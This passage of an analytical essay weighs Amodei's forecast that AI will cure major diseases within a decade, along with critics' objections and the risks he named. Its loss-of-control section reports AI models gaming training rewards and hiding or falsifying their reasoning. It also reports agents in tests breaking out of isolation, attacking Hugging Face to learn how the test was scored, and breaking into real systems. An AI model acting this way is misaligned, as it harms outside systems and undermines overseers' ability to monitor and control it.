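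The critics' arguments support "very unlikely" better than "impossible". A drug that reaches patients in 2033 would still meet Amodei's deadline, provided it worked almost perfectly and doctors could give it to nearly everyone who needed it. None of the critics gave a probability, so it is also hard to tell how much they disagree with each other. Ricks's "not likely" could mean one chance in five or one in a thousand, and Amodei's "I think" is no more precise.

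### What would count as a cure

Some of the disagreement is about what words mean. The Argument, an online magazine, asked in June 2026 what it would mean to "cure cancer". One possible test is whether people who have had cancer are as likely to be alive five years later as people who never had it. Meeting that test would be wonderful, but people would still get cancer and go through treatment.

Technology executives use the phrase "cure cancer" loosely. According to The Argument, when Hassabis says that AlphaFold will one day cure cancer, he means that AI tools will speed up the search for drugs. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, told a story about a man who had used ChatGPT to help get a personalised cancer vaccine for his dog. ChatGPT helped the owner find the right people, machines and techniques, but it didn't make the vaccine. The treatment extended the dog's life but didn't cure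 it.

Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who collected the replies on X, objected that cancer is "more than one thing" and will take more than a decade to eradicate. He called the forecast for mental illness "absolute fantasy", and the writer Alheli Picazo also objected that mental illness doesn't work like that. Amodei knows that cancer is many diseases, and his 2024 essay made an exception for rare and difficult types. The film made no such exception, so Marcus's objection about cancer is a fair reply to it.

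Kirchuk took a middle position. He thinks medicine could realistically turn advanced cancer into a chronic disease "people live with, like HIV". People with HIV can now expect a nearly normal lifespan if they keep taking their pills. If the same happened with cancer, deaths could fall far enough to meet half of the test in Amodei's essay, which requires a 95% fall in both deaths and new cases. But more people would be living with cancer, so it would not be a disease of the past.

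HIV also shows how slowly a good treatment can spread. Effective drug combinations arrived in 1996, but worldwide deaths kept rising until 2004 because most patients lived in countries that couldn't afford the drugs. By 2024 annual deaths had fallen about 70% from that peak, but some 630,000 people still died that year.

Eric Kelsic, who runs the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, took another middle position in August. He told Transformer that AI won't cure cancer but will "absolutely" be a critical part of how people cure all disease. He seems to mean that scientists will do the curing with AI as one of their tools. Amodei said something close to this at Nasdaq, where his forecast was about AI working with human researchers. Kelsic's view is much easier to defend than Amodei's because he gave no date.

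### Too little data, and a test of 50 companies

Rich Law, another critic on X, wrote that data exist for less than 1% of biology. He expects AI to yield "a few better drugs slightly faster" over the ten years. Nobody can measure what share of biology scientists have recorded, so the 1% is a figure of speech, but specialists who work with such data make the same complaint. Martin Borch Jensen, chief scientist of Gordian Biotechnology, told Transformer that AI will get stuck on questions that need data "we can't scale". The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe doubts that anyone can clean up the old records.

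These objections mainly concern the AI of the next few years. They would be weaker if AI got much better at running experiments, and they apply more to some diseases than to others, as the earlier discussion of missing data showed.

Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, told The Wall Street Journal that Vertex had evaluated about 50 AI companies using a database of 10,000 drug compounds, and that none had produced a working drug independently. According to Ramesh, Leiden's phrase "complete BS" referred to the claim that AI could cure 90% of human diseases within seven years. Shrivastav, in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*, instead presents it as a verdict on the forecasts of Amodei, Hassabis and Elon Musk.

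Fifty failures out of fifty would be striking evidence if Vertex published the details. The news reports don't give the names of the companies, the date of the test or what Vertex counted as a working drug. A test of whether AI can find a drug "independently" is also relevant mainly to the boldest claims for AI, and it provides little evidence of how much faster Vertex's own chemists could work with it.

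### Using the forecast to sell shares

Some critics objected most to the forecast's use in a share offering. Rami Elghandour, a biotech executive who has led the CAR-T developer Arcellx, wrote that this reeked "of desperation", TechSpot reports. Marcus had published an essay moments earlier on why he wouldn't touch the offering "with a ten-foot pole".

Elghandour's word looks wrong in hindsight, because a company desperate for buyers couldn't have priced its shares above the range it first gave, as Anthropic did. A better version of his objection is that investors can't easily judge a claim about four diseases in 2036, and a company selling shares has a reason to drop awkward conditions. The film left out most of the conditions in Amodei's essay.

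Others had already connected Amodei's medical claims with money. In March a radiologist named White disputed his account of how AI had affected radiology. *Radiologists criticize Anthropic CEO’s recent comments about the specialty* (Radiology Business, 2026) quotes White as writing that "the desire to continue raising money doesn't change the past". Bettelheim (2026), in *AI giants lean into health care to stall public backlash*, suggested another motive, that AI companies would rather be known for new cures than for expensive electricity.

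#### The comparison with Elizabeth Holmes

Many of the angriest replies compared Amodei to Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos. Holmes told investors that her company's machine could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood, but Theranos ran most of its tests on other companies' machines. In January 2022, a jury convicted her of defrauding investors, and a judge later sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison.

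Marcus wrote that Amodei's promises "would have made Elizabeth Holmes blush". The virologist Angela Rasmussen posted a parody of Theranos's sales pitch. An opinion column in The Washington Times (2026) had already named Holmes in April, along with the founders of Uber and WeWork, while discussing Anthropic's management and planned listing rather than medicine.

The journalist Charlotte Alter asked how saying that AI "can" cure cancer differs from saying that Theranos "can" test blood, if in both cases the word means that it may one day be possible. The difference is that Holmes misled investors about what her machine could already do, and they could have found out by looking inside the laboratory. Amodei was making a forecast, so nobody can yet check whether he is right. Anthropic has been fairly open about the present state of its research. Ramesh notes that the company's October update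 described most of its drug work as preclinical, and Anthropic released the data from its protein study.

A forecast can still mislead investors. American law protects many company forecasts from lawsuits, but not those made in initial public offerings. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that an opinion in the document a company files to register its shares can be misleading if the speaker doesn't really hold it, or if the company leaves out facts about its basis that investors would need. So adding "I think" wouldn't by itself keep a forecast from being misleading.

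There is no sign that Amodei disbelieves his forecast. He has been making versions of it since 2024, and he went into biology long before he had shares to sell. It is less clear whether the film told investors enough about the basis for the forecast, because he gave a date and named four diseases but left out the reasoning in the essay. It is reasonable to criticize a sales film for that omission, but the omission falls far short of showing fraud.

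#### Who pays if the cures don't come

Jory Bell, who invests in biotech companies that use AI, told Transformer that companies which take huge sums on a promise to cure all disease are "potentially poisoning the well". If the cures don't appear, investors may also turn against companies with more modest plans. Bell would lose money if that happened, but he also has a reason to want the hype to continue for now, so his warning deserves some weight.

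The physician Emilia Javorsky thinks the promise does harm in another way. In *AI and Cancer*, an episode of the podcast *Your Undivided Attention*, she argues that companies use it to justify an unrestrained race for profit. If superintelligence would cure cancer, anyone who wanted to slow its development would seem to be keeping a cure from patients. Javorsky agrees that AI can revolutionise medicine, "but not in the way we're being sold". She works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build superintelligence.

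Emma Pierson, a professor of AI at Berkeley whom Amodei once mentored, carries a mutation that gives her about a one in four chance of breast cancer, so she could benefit from the progress he forecasts. She doesn't deny that faster AI development might bring a cure sooner. But Transformer quotes her as willing to "wait a little longer for a cure" so that people can develop AI more carefully, even if waiting means losing her fertility.

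### The optimists

Hassabis has made forecasts at least as bold as Amodei's. Shrivastav reports that he has spoken of an "end of disease" within the next decade, with cures for every illness. Ramesh reports that he said at the Indian Institute of Science that AI might cut drug development from the usual ten years or so to months or even weeks. He deserves to be taken seriously because he has already led one project that did decades of work in a very short time. In 2021 DeepMind released predicted structures for every human protein, after biologists had spent about 50 years working out half of them. Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for this work.

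Hassabis also said, in a qualification that headlines tend to omit, that predicting a protein's shape is only one part of making a medicine, and that researchers still have to show that a compound works and doesn't cause harm. Designing a molecule in weeks could be realistic, but developing a whole drug in that time would not even allow researchers to see whether a patient got better. Hassabis has an interest in the outcome because he runs Isomorphic Labs, which hopes to sell drugs designed with AI.

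In early November 2026, Brockman said he expected significant strides in biology and health, including the treatment of diseases, within 12 to 18 months, or by about May 2028. The short timeframe is welcome, but "significant strides" is vague enough to fit almost any good result. He has also suggested that AI could eventually make death a choice.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more careful, writing in September 2025 that "maybe" AI could work out how to cure cancer with ten gigawatts of computing power. According to Transformer, AI data centres worldwide already use about 30 gigawatts, but mostly for other things, so this doesn't show that he was wrong. Musk's forecast, as Shrivastav reports it, is mainly about access. He thinks everyone could eventually get medical care as good as the US president's.

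Optimism about AI in medicine extends beyond the people who own AI companies. When Anthropic launched Claude Science in June, Poltorak asked eight scientists at Northeastern University in Boston about it, and their overall answer was that it would help speed up drug discovery. This was an expectation at launch, not a report of results, and it doesn't imply that they believed in cures by 2036.

Vas Narasimhan of Novartis has given the most useful estimate, because he explained which parts of drug development AI could shorten. According to The Decoder, he thinks AI could sharply cut the parts that take up about 40% of the total time, but would barely change the wait for biological results in animal tests, cell models and trials. Removing that 40% entirely from a twelve-year process would leave 7.2 years, which fits his forecast of seven or eight.

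Narasimhan thinks the hardest problem will still be knowing whether a target is the right one for a disease. But he considers even these gains huge. The large drug companies spend $150 billion to $200 billion a year on research, he says, and have produced only 800 to 1,000 drugs in 120 years. His estimate is far below a tenfold speed-up, even though he is enthusiastic about AI and would profit from it.

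### How much weight the reactions deserve

The replies to the film can't show what most biologists think. People chose whether to respond, and those who found the forecast plausible had less reason to post about it. Marcus then picked replies that supported his own view. The number of likes isn't a reliable measure of biologists' opinions either. Rasmussen's joke had about 16,000 likes by the time Marcus copied it, while Ricks's reply had 575.

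People on both sides have money or reputation at stake. Amodei, Hassabis and Brockman gain if people expect great things from AI. Drug executives may not want investors to think that a software company can replace them, and Marcus has spent years arguing that large language models are overrated. The most persuasive critics are therefore the three who had something to gain from optimism but still thought the date was wrong. Wong invests in biotechnology, Kirchuk develops cancer drugs, and Topol has staked much of his public reputation on AI improving medicine.

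Someone who has run clinical trials knows how long they take, but may have little idea what AI will be able to do in 2030. Sceptics have a poor record of predicting AI progress. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Members of the public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it too, but by less. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

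This is a good reason not to trust a biologist who says that AI will never be clever enough to help. But Todd did not score medical outcomes, and most of the film's critics were talking about trials, data and the nature of the diseases. Those objections could still hold even if AI improves much faster than the critics expect. Todd also found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, even about their own technology. Amodei is one of those leaders, and his daily work is further from medicine than from AI.

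Medical experts have misjudged timelines in both directions. In 2003 Andrew von Eschenbach, a cancer surgeon and then head of the US National Cancer Institute, set the goal of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015. Nearly 600,000 Americans died of cancer in 2015. In early 2020 many vaccine specialists thought 12 to 18 months was too optimistic for a Covid-19 vaccine, but Britain authorised one in under 11 months. Von Eschenbach's goal is more comparable to the film's forecast, since it also covered hundreds of diseases and set a deadline about a decade away.

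A proper survey avoids the problem of who chooses to reply, but the questions are often too broad to be much help here. In 2024, the Pew Research Center asked about 1,000 AI experts and 5,400 American adults how AI would affect medical care over the next 20 years. Among the experts, 84% expected a positive effect, compared with 44% of the public. The question was not about cures, so Topol and Ricks could give the same answer as Amodei.

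## The risks he named and the evidence for them

In the Nasdaq speech, Amodei named three ways AI could do serious harm: misuse by individuals or nation-states, economic disruption, and loss of human control. The evidence from 2026 is strongest for loss of control, because AI agents broke into outside computer systems several times during tests. People have also tried to use AI to make biological weapons, though there is little public evidence that it has brought them close to succeeding. White-collar jobs have become scarcer in the United States, but nobody knows how much of that is due to AI.

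Amodei promised to develop AI slowly enough to keep it safe. That promise is in tension with his medical forecast, because he believes the AI he expects to transform medicine is also dangerous.

### Misuse

The founders' letter, which Turner quotes, gives cyberattacks and the design of biological weapons as examples of misuse. Biological weapons research is hard to separate from medicine. A scientist developing a vaccine needs to know how a virus enters cells and avoids the immune system, and so does someone who wants to make the virus more dangerous. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and his colleagues at a small American drug company took a program that normally avoids toxic molecules and had it look for them instead. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules, including a known nerve agent. The researchers didn't make any of them.

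Turning a design into a weapon is hard, because somebody still has to do the laboratory work and produce enough of the substance. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. In the Active Site trial described earlier, AI gave beginners no detectable advantage in basic virology, although the trial tested models from mid-2025.

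This is only partly reassuring if the compression claim is right. Amodei's forecast depends on AI getting much better at guiding laboratory work, which would remove some of the protection. AI might even speed up a weapon-maker more than a drug company, because most of a drug's development time goes to trials and review, which a weapon-maker would skip.

On 13 September, Amodei told CBS that Anthropic had just published a report on people misusing AI models to develop biological weapons. He said he woke up to such reports every morning, according to 华尔街见闻. He was describing attempts rather than successes, and Anthropic can't easily tell from what people ask Claude whether they could have carried out their plans.

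The founders say the company has "strict guardrails and trusted access programs" to prevent misuse. Since 2025 Anthropic has run its strongest models alongside separate software that checks questions and answers for signs of weapons work and can block a reply. Trusted access gives approved researchers more freedom. Amodei told CBS that people mocked him almost daily because biology students found the models unusable, and that he would rather put up with this than learn that someone had used Claude to kill people.

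Even an accurate filter will block mostly innocent people, because so few users want to build a weapon. Suppose one biology question in 100,000 comes from someone who does, and the filter stops 99% of those questions but also 1% of the rest. It will block about 1,000 questions from students and scientists for every dangerous one it stops. Anthropic may still be right to accept that, since missing one dangerous question could do more harm than annoying a thousand users.

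The checks probably hinder research most in infectious diseases, poisons and gene therapy, which often uses modified viruses. Trusted access should help, but a large drug company can prove its identity much more easily than a student or a one-person start-up can. Amodei's forecast relies partly on small teams being able to run many more projects, so the checks could slow down some of the people he is counting on.

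### Economic disruption

The founders expect disruption "similar to what has happened with previous technologies but greater in magnitude". AI could cause it by doing office work more cheaply than people can, and by taking over that work faster than they can find other jobs. A company could reduce its staff without dismissing anyone by no longer hiring beginners, the group Amodei was most worried about in 2025.

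A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026), is consistent with this. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and suggest AI as a possible cause.

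The timing casts doubt on that explanation, because April 2023 was only five months after the release of ChatGPT, when few companies could have handed much work to AI. Interest rates had just risen from near zero to about 5%, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Either could have led employers to stop recruiting. The figure of 1.5 million, unlike the fall of 700,000, also depends on the assumption that white-collar employment would have kept growing at its old pace.

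AI may well have become the main cause since then, because it can now do far more office work than in 2023. Researchers could check this by comparing, within the same companies, hiring for jobs AI does well with hiring for similar jobs it does badly. If AI is responsible, the difference should have grown in 2025 and 2026. For now, the report is good evidence of a problem in white-collar hiring, but only weak evidence of its cause.

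This risk is also hard to separate from the medical forecast. An AI that can do most of a biologist's work can probably do most of an accountant's, so if the forecast comes true, large changes to office work are likely too. About half the US population gets health insurance through an employer, so some people who lose their jobs could also lose access to treatment just as treatments improve.

### Loss of control

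Developers train AI models partly by rewarding them for passing tests. In the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) explains that as models become more capable, they also get better at earning the reward without doing what the developers wanted, for example by cheating or getting round a safety rule. Researchers used to catch much of this by reading the reasoning models wrote before acting. Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it.

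In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking part in a cybersecurity test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with each other, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

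Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was small. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) treated the incident as one of his two main reasons for wanting AI development to slow down. The other was that AI had begun to speed up AI research. He worried that within 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027), a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He told other companies to act as if the incident had happened to them.

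Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four similar cases, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, the model uploaded harmful software to a public repository that programmers download from.

Human error explains part of this, and breaking into a system in the belief that it is a drill is less alarming than doing so knowingly. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic still judged the models' behavior misaligned, meaning contrary to what their developers intended, because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their task recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done in these four cases. Anthropic was judging its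 own product, so its finding of recklessness, which reflects badly on the company, is easier to trust than its finding of no concealment.

These incidents happened in tests designed to bring out hacking skills, so they are weak evidence of how often Claude would do such a thing while helping a chemist. But they show that a model can cause trouble outside a test when its developers make an ordinary mistake. Developers will make more mistakes, and those mistakes will do more harm if the models are more powerful.

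The agents in July bear an uncomfortable resemblance to Amodei's "country of geniuses", whose members would also work together. The agents were far fewer and less capable, but they cooperated on a goal their developers hadn't given them.

### The promise to slow down

Amodei said at Nasdaq, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." Open Magazine also quotes his promise to take "as long as is necessary to have confidence" that AI systems are safe and will stay under human control. He didn't say who has to be confident or what evidence would be enough, so even a company that became confident quickly could keep this promise, as could a very cautious one.

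On CNBC the same day, Amodei compared slowing down to driving at 90 miles an hour instead of 200. AI progress had been moving at 60 in this comparison, so he was proposing that Anthropic go 50% faster than before, though slower than it could. He said the company would spend "the rest of that surplus" on building the model in the right way.

Even 90 may be too low. Huamani reports METR's finding that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year ago, largely with the help of AI, and doubling 60 gives 120. The comparison is only a metaphor, and METR may have measured mostly the months before Amodei called for a slowdown, but an outsider looking at Anthropic in November would have seen it speeding up.

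The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code a day as two years earlier, and AI wrote 80% of the company's code. Anthropic and others call the end point of this trend "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems design and train their own successors without human direction.

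#### Whether Anthropic would slow down alone

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, analyzed the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). He concluded that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but that the rest of its plan for pacing AI development depended on the whole industry. He also thought that the core of the business plan was to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic told investors it would otherwise lose to its rivals. If he is right, Anthropic has asked investors to fund a process it has warned the public about.

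The September essay supports the first part of his reading. Amodei proposed three steps, and Anthropic committed itself only to the first:

1. Each leading AI company gives independent evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

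Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic would likewise support a complete pause only if several well-resourced labs in several countries stopped under the same conditions. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*) that he didn't think this was "a genuine call to slow down".

Since then, Anthropic has done slightly more than Mowshowitz expected. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei disclosed a delay of at least six weeks in the first stage of training the company's next model, to allow time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. No incident had forced the delay, and Amodei said he would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than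 a few months apart.

The delay is substantial for a company in a race, but short compared with the "extra year or two" that Amodei thought could greatly reduce the danger. Anthropic would need almost nine such delays to gain one year, and its rivals have not promised to delay as well.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Today this would slow development only a little. If each generation of models takes 60 days to build the next, the wait lengthens the cycle to 74 days. The effect would grow as AI research sped up. Even if a model could build its successor instantly, the rule would allow at most about 26 generations a year. That is still far too many for people to test properly, and Amodei presents the rule only as a first step towards a speed limit.

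#### Warnings from inside the companies

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He said some people working on AI thought it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. Amodei responded to the controversy with his first essay on pacing, and he told CBS that he and Coxon were saying the same thing. Both think AI is dangerous and moving too fast, but Coxon resigned because they disagree about whether Anthropic can be trusted to handle that.

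Others share Coxon's concerns. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want to stop training new models entirely. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. These sources are anonymous, and worried people have more reason to call a journalist. But they know models that outsiders can't examine, and it's unlikely that so many people are all wrong about what their colleagues think.

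Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of models. The spokesperson also said Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and pointed to the delay in training. This is a sensible answer about where the danger lies, but it means Anthropic can't satisfy the worried employees just by not selling a model.

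### What protects the promise

Ordinary shareholders would find it very hard to make Anthropic go faster. As a public benefit corporation, it doesn't have to put their profits first. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. Fortune reported in October that a single special share, which the founders control together, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he thinks looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

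These arrangements protect the founders' freedom to slow down but don't require them to do so. Business pressure can also come from spending commitments, not just shareholders. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic had $17 billion in third-quarter revenue and has committed to spend $900.9 billion on infrastructure. The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate, so the company has to keep growing very fast to pay for them. Amodei seems aware of the danger. According to Quartz, he wrote in January that the trillions of dollars at stake in AI were a "trap".

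Politicians are pushing in different directions. Stan covered Senator Moreno's October complaint that Amodei frightened people too much, while other politicians want to ban the most powerful AI.

The outside evaluators may be the best protection. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. They can report incidents and check whether Anthropic follows its own rules, and METR has already published one finding that was awkward for the company. Bank supervisors, however, have the legal power to order a bank to stop doing something, while Anthropic's evaluators can only tell people what the company is doing. When CBS asked whether inspectors could keep up with the technology, Amodei replied that they could say how fast a pace they could handle, which might help set a limit. Such a limit would be binding if it became law.

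Others think companies shouldn't be making these decisions at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it proposed slowing everyone down, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. OpenAI said in June that no single lab should decide the pace of innovation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Amodei partly agrees, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he asks for legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit both self-improvement and the general speed of progress.

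### Patients who wait and people at risk

In the September essay, Amodei wrote that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years", then asked the industry to slow down. He didn't say how much a slowdown would delay the cures.

In the CBS interview, he also said that his father's disease was hepatitis C, which his other accounts of the death leave out, and put the cure rate at the time at about 40%. Knowing the disease makes it possible to check the story. The pills that cure about 95% of patients reached the market in 2013 and 2014, seven or eight years after Riccardo Amodei died, not three or four. Biologists had identified the virus in 1989, but chemists didn't make sofosbuvir, the most important of the new drugs, until 2007. The Food and Drug Administration approved it six years later. Most of the delay came before there was a drug to test, which supports Amodei's view that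 faster discovery saves lives. Some of that delay, though, was the time biologists needed to learn to grow the virus in a laboratory.

Whether delaying powerful AI would save lives depends on how many people an AI disaster would kill and how much the delay would lower its chance. Cancer kills about ten million people a year worldwide. As a rough calculation, suppose powerful AI would prevent all those deaths, and a one-year delay in building it would put this off by a full year. Ten million more people would then die of cancer. A loss of control that killed everyone would mean more than eight billion deaths, so the delay would save lives on average if it lowered the chance of such a disaster by more than about one in 800. But if the worst realistic disaster would kill one million people, the delay would cause more deaths than it prevented, even if it removed the danger completely.

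Amodei thinks the size of the risk depends on what developers do, and he objects to treating it as a fixed probability, like a roll of "grim cosmic dice". That seems right, and it means the value of a delay depends entirely on what people do with the time.

#### Go faster

In September, Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued against a slowdown. His advice was to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). He sells the chips companies need to do so, but there is a good case for his view that doesn't depend on his interests. Millions of people will certainly die of diseases that research could one day cure, whereas the worst AI disasters may never happen. Developers also learn how to make models safe partly by building and using them. If careful companies wait, less careful ones may overtake them and then have the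 best tools for attack and defence.

This argument is weaker for medicine than it looks. Companies and regulators could also make treatments available sooner by recruiting patients faster and cutting the idle time between trials, neither of which requires a more dangerous model. Someone who cares mainly about patients should try those measures first. The argument also assumes that safety research will keep up by itself, which the incidents of 2026 make harder to believe.

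#### Slow down but continue

Amodei thinks extra time is worth far more now than it was in 2023, when campaigners first asked for a pause. The models of that time couldn't act or deceive well enough for researchers to learn much from them, and he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can observe and try to correct. He rejects a complete stop because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because of the benefits, and because he believes safe development is possible. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe development wasn't possible.

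In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this last point without arguing for it. He says careful work solves most problems with today's systems but may not be enough for much more capable ones. He also criticises the "race to the top", Amodei's idea that a successful, careful company will lead others to copy its safety practices. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate", so pulling rivals up to them isn't worth the extra speed.

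#### Stop

A researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". If so, Amodei's plan has a serious gap, because it relies on tests to show when it is safe to continue, and a model that can fool its testers will pass. The only safe choice would then be to stop before building such a model. Patients could still get some of the benefits, since scientists could keep using the models they already have.

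Senator Sanders and Representative Casar have proposed a ban on artificial superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years. Amodei told CBS that a total ban was the wrong direction because the world would never get the medical breakthroughs, an outcome he couldn't accept. But a later government could lift the ban once researchers knew how to control such systems, so "never" is too strong. Enforcement is a bigger problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* noted that labs had no way to confirm that their rivals had stopped, no agreed threshold for going too fast, and no body with the authority to call a pause. Evaluators inside every leading company could confirm whether it had stopped, so Amodei's first step would help those who want to stop as well as those who want to slow down.

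Of the three, slowing down has the best case at the moment. It would harm patients somewhat, but much less than a long ban would, and the incidents suggest that safety work is behind. But the case is for a slowdown that lasts long enough to matter and binds every leading company, and six weeks at one company is only a small part of that.

### Whether narrower AI would be enough

One possible way to avoid these risks would be to build AI that is very good at biology and little else. A program that predicts protein shapes can't break into a computer network or replace an accountant. The main objection is that such a program also can't choose a research question or plan a long project, and Amodei's forecast depends on a "virtual biologist" that does both. Narrow programs are best at designing molecules, but a well-designed molecule doesn't help if it acts on the wrong biological target.

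Narrow AI is not automatically safer from misuse. A general model such as Claude can refuse a suspicious request, but a protein-design program does whatever its user asks, and anyone who has downloaded it can run it in private. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of its training data. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the training data of Evo 2, a DNA model. Like Claude's filters, this safeguard also hinders legitimate work, because it makes the model less useful to people developing vaccines against those viruses.

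Mills also mentions that some people would prefer companies to keep their strongest models to themselves and give outsiders access only through products for science, mathematics and other fields. A drug company could then receive a design without controlling the model that made it. This would make misuse harder but do little about loss of control, because the model would still exist. It would also leave a few AI companies to decide which diseases got the best help.

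A more promising compromise is to combine existing general models with specialist programs and limit what they can access outside the laboratory. Anthropic's protein study worked roughly this way, with Claude choosing among programs that other researchers had built. Such systems could probably deliver much of the gain possible in the next ten years, because trials will limit how many new treatments arrive in that time anyway. They would be much less likely to deliver a century of progress, which Amodei thinks requires AI that can make the great discoveries itself.
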